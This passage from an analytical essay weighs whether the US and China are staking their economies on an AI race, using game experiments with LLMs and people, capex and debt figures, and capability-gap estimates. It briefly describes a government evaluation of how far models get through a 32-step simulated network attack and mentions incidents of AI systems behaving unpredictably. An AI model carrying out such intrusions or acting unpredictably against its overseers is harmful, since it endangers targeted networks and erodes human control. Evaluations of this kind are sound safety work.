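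| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22% and 33% of the first five rounds, respectively, across all levels of risk. Opus 5 chose it in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. This pattern happens to suit a player facing its own copy, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones when the maximum risk is 10% and much less when it is 90%.

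GPT-5.4 nano's average is close to the human one, but Pham and colleagues warn against reading much into such matches. People differed widely from one another, while most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. A program that grouped the first five rounds of each race by similarity found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5 nano's races followed one of three mostly safe patterns.

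The models were also very easy to steer. Pham and colleagues added to the prompt a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models could follow the game. In a separate test, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Qwen was not one of the seven models, and the larger ones may well do better, but Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for them.

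Such a simulation is therefore weak evidence about governments. If one sentence about an executive can turn a cautious player into a reckless one, simulated American and Chinese leaders will largely behave as the prompt describes them. The study is more relevant to governments that ask such models for strategic advice, since the answer could depend heavily on how an official words the question.

### Intelligence Rising

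Role-playing games give players much more freedom. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they compete to build AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, and it can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often by rolling dice.

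*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games that three of the researchers led between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, so the players were much better informed than the online recruits in the race experiment.

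When research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing each other. They told governments how important safety was but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, but no team took it.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and usually at least one party broke it. The agreements still seem to have been worthwhile. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, good endings almost always needed coordination between competitors, and games often went better when players paused before reaching the most advanced AI. This fits Goertzel's picture, in which both sides would gain from restraint but struggle to keep to it.

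The players also did more than choose between two stakes. Spying was widespread, and a team that had fallen behind could steal the leader's work. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Spying and attacks make a large stake less attractive, because the money may end up helping a rival or provoking a war. The proposals for deterrence by sabotage rely on the threat of such an attack, but in these games the danger often failed to stop the race. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, so a winner did not always have the prize to itself.

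Gruetzemacher and colleagues rarely say how often something happened, and the way they gathered their evidence makes it hard to tell. The three facilitators designed the game, ruled on which actions worked and interpreted the results. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Some of the patterns may also come from the rules. For instance, the rules gave teams fixed conditions for victory, and after an agreement the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. That question may have prompted players to consider cheating.

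Players came mostly from Europe and North America, and those who played China portrayed it as steadier than the United States and at least as serious about safety. This reflects what educated Westerners expect of Beijing, and they could be wrong. The games are more useful for finding moves that a simple model misses than for estimating how likely a government is to make them. They also don't test whether a country would overborrow. Each team had an abstract budget, and none of the twelve recurring patterns that the facilitators list involves debt or a financial crisis.

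### Spending in laboratory contests

Contest experiments are closer to the question of how much to spend. Typically, each person receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to spend on a chance of winning a prize. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed these experiments in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* and found that people usually spend more than the Nash equilibrium amount, with a median excess of 72%.

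With that excess, two equal rivals in Tullock's basic contest would each stake 43 instead of 25 for a prize of 100. Their total of 86 is not far below Goertzel's figure. But the excess may be smaller for two players. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) re-examines data from 30 Tullock contests in which earlier researchers had found that overspending grows with the number of contestants. This is another reason to think heavy spending is more likely among many AI firms than between two governments. In the same data, overspending first rises and then falls as contestants have more money relative to the prize.

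The laboratory results support Goertzel's conclusion better than his explanation. People in these contests stake well above the equilibrium amount, so some of them could gain by spending less even if their rivals did not. If both countries stake 43, each has an expected gain of 7. A country that cut its stake to about 23 while its rival stayed at 43 would win only 34% of the time, but its expected gain would rise to about 12. Advice like Marcus's would help that country even if its rival ignored it.

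That depends on why people overspend, and Sheremeta lists several explanations. If they miscalculate or misjudge their chances, better advice should help. If they enjoy winning for its own sake, the prize is worth more to them than the experimenter thinks, and a rational player would stake 43 if winning were worth 172. Winning is likewise worth more to a government that cares about national prestige. People may also compare themselves with their rivals, which raises spending even in equilibrium.

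Applying the 72% figure to two governments would be a mistake. Sheremeta's other main finding is that people in identical positions behave very differently, so the typical result is a poor guide to any particular pair. Governments also decide in groups, and Sheremeta and Jingjing Zhang found in 2010 that two-person teams bid less than individuals, with less variation. People also overspend less when they have earned the money than when the experimenter gives it to them. AI companies spend their own profits but also a great deal of other people's money, so it is hard to say which case is closer to theirs.

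### Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas

When people have only two choices, they depart from theory in the opposite direction, and some cooperate even when the prisoner's dilemma is played only once. In experiments Pedro Dal Bó published in 2005, people cooperated roughly 10% of the time when the game lasted a single round, and nearly 40% of the time when each round had a 75% chance of leading to another.

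In 2018, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette surveyed the experiments on repeated games and found that cooperation is more common when it can be an equilibrium, but that this alone does not lead most people to cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only when cooperating is a good choice even for someone who is quite unsure what the other player will do.

This is a much harder test for the two countries to pass. In the repeated game over stakes, restraint could be an equilibrium if δ, the weight each country puts on the next round, was at least 0.4. That calculation assumes that each is confident the other will start by holding back. Suppose instead that a country thinks its rival is equally likely to race from the start or to follow the grim strategy, holding back until the other side races. If the rival races from the start, a country that holds back loses 16 in the first round. If the rival follows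 the grim strategy, racing gains 16 at once but costs 24 in every later round. Holding back is then the better bet only if

24δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 32

which requires δ to be at least 0.57. With a weight between 0.4 and 0.57, both governments could be patient enough to sustain restraint and still race because neither is sure enough of the other.

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often use strategies like tit for tat, which fits the copying in their own experiment. But people in laboratory experiments usually play dozens of games with different partners. As they gain experience, cooperation tends to fall where it is hard to sustain and rise where it is easy. Washington and Beijing would make their first attempt without that practice, and each might not find out for months whether the other had held back.

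## What each country has staked

Goertzel describes the United States and China as both all-in, so that a failed or late bet would cause a financial crisis in either country. Four measures help to judge whether he is right. Spending in dollars shows how the rivals compare. Spending as a share of national output shows how much a total loss would hurt each country, and spending as a share of the investors' cash flow shows whether they can pay out of income. The amount borrowed matters most, because a firm that cannot repay its loans passes its loss on to the lenders.

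### American spending and debt

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, together expect capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026. That is about 2.3% of American output, which is roughly $32 trillion. Only part of it is for AI. Amazon's cloud unit, for example, accounted for about two-thirds of the company's spending in the third quarter. But the total also leaves out other big spenders. SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion this year and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

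Guidance for 2027 is still vague. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars. Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies goes up to $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

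The four firms can barely pay for this out of income. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital expenditure was $496.7 billion and their operating cash flow was $498 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, capital expenditure took 64% of operating cash flow. Goertzel's figure in August was 94%, so his warning on this point has already come true. Alphabet and Meta bought back none of their own shares in those nine months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025, so they have already used up one of the easier ways to find money.

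Borrowing fills the gap. LaC News24 reports that the four firms and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the same nine months, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion in 2027. These second-hand figures are rough, but they suggest that the largest firms are not close to default, because the four could cover $218 billion with about four months of operating cash flow if they stopped building.

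Stopping is harder than that sum implies, because the firms have also made commitments that do not count as debt. At the end of September, Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that have not started. Together these are more than five times its capital expenditure for the year. They run over many years, and some cover energy and inventory for resale, so not all of this money is at risk on AI. Meta has arranged for other investors to pay most of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. It will pay 20% and rent the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. Goertzel cites an estimate of $1.65 trillion for the off-balance-sheet AI commitments of all the big technology firms.

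The American economy as a whole has come to depend on this spending. A commentary in Caixin Global attributes nearly half of American economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI-related investment. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* puts growth in the first half of 2025 at 0.1% without information-processing equipment and software. The industry's spending is only 2% of output, but it has nearly doubled in a year. That increase adds about 1% of output, which is half of the roughly 2% by which the American economy usually grows. These figures exaggerate the dependence somewhat because many of the chips and servers are imports, which do not add to American output. Still, a sudden halt in spending could cause a recession even if every borrower repaid its loans.

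### Chinese spending

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the combined capital expenditure of ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu was about $35 billion in 2024 and more than $50 billion in 2025, and should reach about $100 billion in 2026 (reported in 聯合新聞網, *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*). The 2026 figure is about 14% of what the four American firms plan to spend, and about 0.5% of China's GDP of roughly $20 trillion.

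The estimate leaves out state spending and Huawei, which builds its own data centres. The third phase of the government's main chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $51 billion) to invest over several years. Local government spending is harder to count, and CSIS notes that 80% of the competition for state support in Chinese industry is local. But if Huawei and all levels of government together spent as much as the four internet firms, the Chinese total would still be only about 27% of what the four American firms spend.

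China looks much closer to the United States in data-centre capacity. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 gigawatts in China, with about 20 more under construction or planned, against about 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. But these totals include ordinary data centres, and the chips inside matter more than the buildings. Goldman Sachs estimated in July that Chinese AI chips deliver 10–30% as much computing per unit of power as imported ones, and that the same amount of computing costs two to four times as much with Chinese chips. China's chance of winning may therefore be even lower than its spending suggests.

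Some of the Chinese firms are stretching their finances as far as the American ones. The table shows capital expenditure and free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure) for the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
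| Meta | $35 billion | −$2 billion |
| Tencent | $12.2 billion | −$10 billion |
| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | −$5 billion |

Tencent's spending came to 39% of its revenue, based on figures in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Alphabet's came to about 41%, if its revenue matched the half-trillion-dollar annual rate reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Tencent spent more in that quarter than in all of 2025, according to *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* (The Business Times). A good part of the gap between the two countries therefore comes from the companies' size rather than their caution.

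Tencent can afford its AI spending for now. Without advance payments for computing power, its free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan (about $2.5 billion), according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Its net debt of 13.7 billion yuan, reported in HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*, is less than a month's profit. ByteDance made a profit of $20 billion in the first half of the year, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, and is reportedly arranging a $29.6 billion loan (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan*, 2026). Alibaba raised about $10 billion by selling new shares. On these figures, China has not staked its economy on AI. A failure would hurt all three companies, but losses on this scale seem unlikely to set off a crisis in a $20 trillion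 economy.

### Separate bets on one outcome

Goertzel's explanation for the American total begins with firms that each make a reasonable bet. A pension fund might put a fifth of its money into each of five AI companies, where each investment has a 60% chance of doubling and otherwise loses everything, like the coin in the Kelly example. If the five outcomes are independent, the fund has about a 1% chance of losing all its money. If all five depend on the same thing, such as AI revenue arriving before 2030, the fund is in effect betting all its money at once, and its chance of losing everything is 40%. The average return is the same in both cases.

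Real companies fall somewhere between. If the correlation between any two of n equal bets is ρ, they spread risk only as well as this number of independent bets:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The last column of the table assumes that the five companies share a single outcome with probability ρ and otherwise succeed or fail independently.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent bets | Chance that all five fail |
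|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 21% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |

Adding companies does little to reduce the risk. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand companies would spread risk no better than two independent bets. A Kelly gambler who knew that all five companies would succeed or fail together would bet 4% of his money on each, or 20% in total.

However, similar bets add up to an excessive one when they rest on the same money, not merely because they are similar. If five companies with separate owners each stake 20% of their own money on one outcome, together they stake 20% of their combined money, which is as prudent as each bet alone. Their bets rest on the same money if one fund owns or lends to all five, or if the companies hold shares in each other and count those shares as a cushion against loss. Goertzel's point therefore depends on how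 far the companies' finances overlap.

American companies' stakes in AI overlap a good deal. The circular deals that Marcus describes link the chipmaker Nvidia to AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic and to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Finance.ua, Meta now plans to raise $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so its suppliers are helping it pay for its purchases.

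Circular deals can make the stake look larger than it is. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns $10 billion of shares, but on net it has spent only $4 billion in cash. Adding the investment to the sales gives $20 billion. The deals also concentrate risk, because if the laboratory fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

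### Who would bear the loss

| Link in the American chain | What holds it together | Who loses if AI revenue is late |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and laboratories | Shares bought by the chipmaker | Chipmakers' shareholders |
| Laboratories and cloud companies | Long contracts for computing power | Cloud companies with idle data centres |
| Cloud companies and suppliers | Orders for chips, buildings and power | Suppliers, or the cloud company if it must pay anyway |
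| Lenders and data-centre owners | Bonds and private loans | Insurers, pension funds and other lenders |

The stake in the bottom row is the one that could turn a bad investment into a financial crisis. Goertzel expects losses to pass through private credit (loans by investment funds rather than banks) to insurers and pension funds, and on to the public if the government steps in. He also thinks AI chips lose their competitive value in three to five years, while Alphabet generally assumes its servers last six. If he is right, owners are understating their costs, and some loans could outlast the value of the chips that secure them.

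Investors have already absorbed a large loss without a crisis. After the third-quarter results, the market value of the big technology firms fell by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua, and Alphabet alone lost about $500 billion in a day. Shareholders who own their shares outright can take a loss like that, but a lender with thin capital may fail. Goertzel cites projections by Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan of about $1.5 trillion in new technology debt over the next few years, which is almost 5% of American output. In 2007, subprime mortgages came to about $1.3 trillion, or 9% of output, and they set off a global crisis because heavily indebted banks and funds held so many of them. Whether the United States is all-in therefore depends less on the four giants, which could probably survive a write-off, than on who has lent to the weaker companies around them. The published totals do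 not show who those lenders are, so Goertzel's claim about the United States is plausible but unproven.

Goertzel expects a slower failure in China, where surplus data centres would push prices down for years while state banks absorbed the losses. Something like this has happened to Chinese electric-car makers, whose total profits fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024 while subsidised rivals multiplied, according to CSIS. But this scenario fits state-backed building better than it fits the private firms that do most of the measured spending. The Straits Times' *Alibaba's AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls* reports that Alibaba's market value has already fallen to $216 billion, less than half of what it was just over a year earlier. Alibaba's shares also trade in New York, so some of its shareholders are American, and any who also own Alphabet have a stake in both sides of the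 race.

### Why China stakes less

Expensive chips alone cannot explain the gap, because in Tullock's basic contest they lower both countries' stakes equally, as in the earlier example of export controls. Even if Chinese chips made computing four times as expensive, both countries would spend the same amount, 16% of the prize. A country that spends one-seventh as much as its rival must either value winning one-seventh as much or be prevented from spending more.

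CSIS describes China's narrower investments as a deliberate strategy to spread AI through manufacturing and consumer services, partly to avoid the risk of a bubble. The government's "AI+" programme follows this approach, which can pay off even if Chinese models stay behind the best American ones. Officials have also worried publicly about overbuilding. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Alibaba's finance chief promises "disciplined investments" with a focus on returns, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*, but a company spending more than it earns would probably promise that anyway.

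The argument that chip supply constrains Chinese firms rests on how they respond when chips become easier or harder to get. The United States has long barred them from buying the most advanced chips, so many rented computing power abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce moved to close this route with an interim rule requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Large data centres also need a licence to offer substantial computing power to Chinese customers. "It sets everyone back in China," said Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who expects the company's next model to take longer to train. Alibaba had planned more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said after the rule that the company might lower its long-term target and total investment, according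 to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

The firms also cannot simply buy Chinese chips instead. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, in The Straits Times, cites unnamed sources who say that Tencent had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. But the same sources say that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand. The start-up Moonshot AI warned that losing computing power abroad could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. Goldman Sachs found in July that Chinese customers were slow to fill new data centres, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce.

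Finance is a weaker explanation, at least for the largest firms. The Caixin Global commentary cites cautious capital markets, low wages that reduce the gain from automation, and a long property slump as causes. Chinese technology companies are also worth much less than American ones, so they can raise less by selling shares. In January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth about 27% as much as Nvidia, according to CSIS. Yet demand from banks was strong enough for ByteDance to enlarge its loan, according to TechNode, and Tencent increased its spending more than sixfold in a year. Lack of money may hold back smaller firms, but the largest seem to be limited more by the supply of chips than by access to credit.

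Constraint therefore explains the big internet firms' behaviour better than choice does, though the government may still be choosing to stake less. The Caixin Global commentary urges Beijing to mobilise state finance for AI infrastructure and calls the resulting waste acceptable. It treats China's smaller stake as a danger, not as prudence.

The two explanations damage Goertzel's argument in different ways. If China has chosen a smaller stake while the United States races, then going all-in is not China's dominant strategy, at least as its government sees it, and the game is not the prisoner's dilemma he describes. If China would go all-in but cannot get the chips, its preferences may be exactly as he says, but the two countries still do not both go all-in, and the United States has less need to race. In Tullock's contest with a prize of 100, suppose that chip controls hold China's stake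 to 1.6. The best American reply is about 11, which is about seven times China's stake but less than half of the 25 the United States would stake against an equal. The United States would win 87% of the time.

That argument for a smaller American stake weakens if the limits on China are temporary. Goertzel thinks the controls have helped China build its own chip industry. By his figures, its self-sufficiency in AI chips has risen from about 20% in 2023 to over 40%, and Morgan Stanley projects about 85% by 2030. Lau also expects the new rule to speed up domestic development. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as production of its own chips grows, and that Tencent plans to stay near its current peak through 2027 and then spend less. American firms deciding on data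 centres that will run into the 2030s cannot assume that China will still be short of chips then.

### Rivalry among American firms

American firms might spend this much even if China had no AI industry, because they also compete with each other. Google loses a dollar of AI revenue whether it goes to Microsoft or Alibaba. In Tullock's basic contest, four equal firms would together spend 75% of the value of the prize, even without a foreign rival.

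The companies' own accounts mostly fit this explanation. Microsoft says it still has "demand that exceeds supply", according to Chittum, and it cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Amazon justifies its plans by the growth it expects in cloud computing. Fitzgerald found no mention of "superintelligence" in Amazon's or Alphabet's results. Executives naturally talk to shareholders about profits, so these accounts are only modest evidence about their motives.

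Google's position shows the commercial pressure more clearly. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that Google built AI into its search engine as chatbots became popular, although searches in its AI Mode bring in less advertising money, and that it is struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google held back, people could take their questions to a rival's chatbot, so it may do better to damage its own most profitable business than to let another American company do it. This competition has the same structure as Goertzel's race, but between companies instead of countries.

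National rivalry could still add to the total. Lenders may accept more risk if they expect Washington to rescue an industry it considers vital to security, and a government worried about China may be reluctant to slow construction. But if commercial rivalry accounts for most of the American stake, a truce with China would not shrink it as much as some might hope. In the earlier example with five equal firms in each country, the American firms together stake 45. If all five Chinese firms withdrew and the prize stayed the same size, the American firms would raise their combined stake to 80, because they would be competing with each other for all of it.

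## Whether the leader takes most, and what each side believes

Commercial rivalry may explain much of the American stake, but Goertzel's argument is about two governments. It holds only if coming second is far worse for a country than coming first, or if the governments believe it is.

Suppose the runner-up gets the same technology as the leader seven months later. In the two-by-two game, where a financial crisis costs 80, going all-in is dominant if the prize is worth more than 60. Avoiding a seven-month delay is worth that much to a country only if the technology is worth over 100 a year to it, which is more than the whole crisis costs. Otherwise, going all-in is justified only if the leader can use those months to gain something the follower cannot win back later.

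### How far ahead the leader is

Several groups have estimated how far Chinese models trail American ones, or how far open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, runs its own tests. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to Epoch's scores in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

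| Estimate | Who trails | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old. CAISI included tests that are not public and found it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, objects that a few of those tests heavily affect the overall rating. It also points out that CAISI and Epoch run models in a simple standard set-up rather than in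 the coding tools that developers train them to use. But *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

A gap that looks tiny as a percentage can represent months of progress, because the percentage depends on the scale. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. On Epoch's index, open models trailed closed ones by 8 points, about 5% of the leader's score. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, differ by roughly the same amount.

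Observers drew opposite conclusions from Kimi K3. It beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The commentator scaling01 disagrees and distinguishes two gaps. Kimi K3 was about as good as the best American models had been some five months earlier, but the trend line suggested that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a gap of 11 months. The second gap matters more for a decisive advantage, because it is the time during which the leader has a capability to itself. But it is a forecast, and it depends on the index. On Epoch's index, the Chinese trend never catches the American one, while on another popular index it overtakes in late 2027. In November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026)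 put the possible lag at up to nine months, as Chinese labs struggle with export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

The leading model changes often, but every leader on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from an American company. Google took the lead from OpenAI on 31 March 2025 and lost it 16 days later. Google went ahead again in November 2025 and in February 2026, and each time OpenAI retook the lead within a month. Most of these leads were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The changes are good evidence that no company can keep a lead for long, but no evidence that a country can't.

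All these scores also measure how good one copy of a model is, not how many copies a country can run. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) estimates that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies around 10%. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at about sixteen to one. These estimates differ widely, but under either one the United States could run many more copies of an equally good model.

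China also moves quickly partly because it can learn from the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, methods and chips. Each American advance therefore helps China advance too, which makes a lead hard to widen. It also means that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than the two countries' current speeds suggest.

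### What a few months could be worth

In ordinary markets, the runner-up does well with users and badly with revenue. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase all use Chinese models, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek report carried by El Financiero as *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, and most of the sites worked. The Chinese model Kimi K3 built its site for $11.91, and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also judge that the newest Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

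Yet China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. One American founder cut his company's monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to a Chinese model, but told the magazine that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. Among companies that sell AI, the leaders take most of the revenue for now. But cheap open models limit what they can charge, and most of the economic value of AI should go to the businesses and people who use it, in both countries.

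A lasting lead is more plausible if AI systems speed up AI research, because the gap in ability could then grow even if the lag in months stayed the same. The commentator scaling01 estimates that the length of the programming tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country seven months ahead can automate tasks about 3.4 times as long as its rival can. If research sped up until the length doubled every month, a seven-month lead would mean tasks 128 times as long. In scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic gains 25 points a year on Epoch's index and Moonshot about 14, which is a slight sign that the leader is pulling away. But Anthropic's figure falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate.

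The published gaps cannot rule out such an acceleration, because they come mostly from years when people did the research. They also leave out models that companies have not released. For example, Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. A company whose AI was speeding up its own research would have a good reason to delay a release, so the lead could grow while becoming harder for outsiders to measure.

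The best evidence on military uses of AI is about hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest models. In a second test, the best American models ran code of their choice on the target in about half of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has found that open models trail by four to seven months on such tasks, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for a newer Chinese model.

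A country that is seven months ahead in hacking can do real harm in that time. The tests are too easy to show whether it could disarm its rival, since the simulated network had no defenders and many deliberate weaknesses. Graylin also points to the delay between having a model and using it. The American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, by which time a seven-month lead is gone. An agency in a hurry could presumably skip some of this process. Graylin adds that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He thinks a government could make a short lead permanent only by launching an all-out attack before the lead ended, and that the victim would probably retaliate.

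The evidence so far fits a race in which the leader gains an advantage for several months at a time better than one in which the leader takes most of the gains. But that evidence comes from before anyone had AI that could let the leader do that, so a government can believe in a decisive lead without contradicting any measurement.

### American beliefs

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race* and opened it by declaring that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. David Sacks, once the president's chief adviser on AI, said that the country was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Key members of the Biden administration had gone further, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. They came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had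 it first would gain lasting dominance. Goertzel's game requires almost exactly these beliefs.

Trump's advisers are less united. Sriram Krishnan, one of his AI advisers, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology rather than China's. A country can win that kind of race through exports, and in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. A government that expected the first country with AGI to take nearly everything would be very unlikely to sell its only serious rival the means to build it. But the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on data centres in South-East Asia suggests such an expectation, so American policy does not follow from any single belief about the race.

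Company heads have often put it more starkly. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post to tell the new president that America had to win "the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. But by October 2026, after several incidents of AI systems behaving unpredictably, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported some kind of slowdown. El Financiero reported that neither government seemed ready to follow.

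American voters may be more willing. In a 2025 Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that urges the United States to out-compete China, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But the question was about safety rules, and people might answer differently if asked how much to spend.

### Chinese plans and ambitions

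China's plans give some support to both sides of the argument. Two of them suggest that the government isn't content to come second. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and basic software.

The more detailed plans are about putting AI to use. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The five-year plan that followed in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which made many countries rich without giving any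 one permanent control. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks the Communist Party is mainly interested in what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

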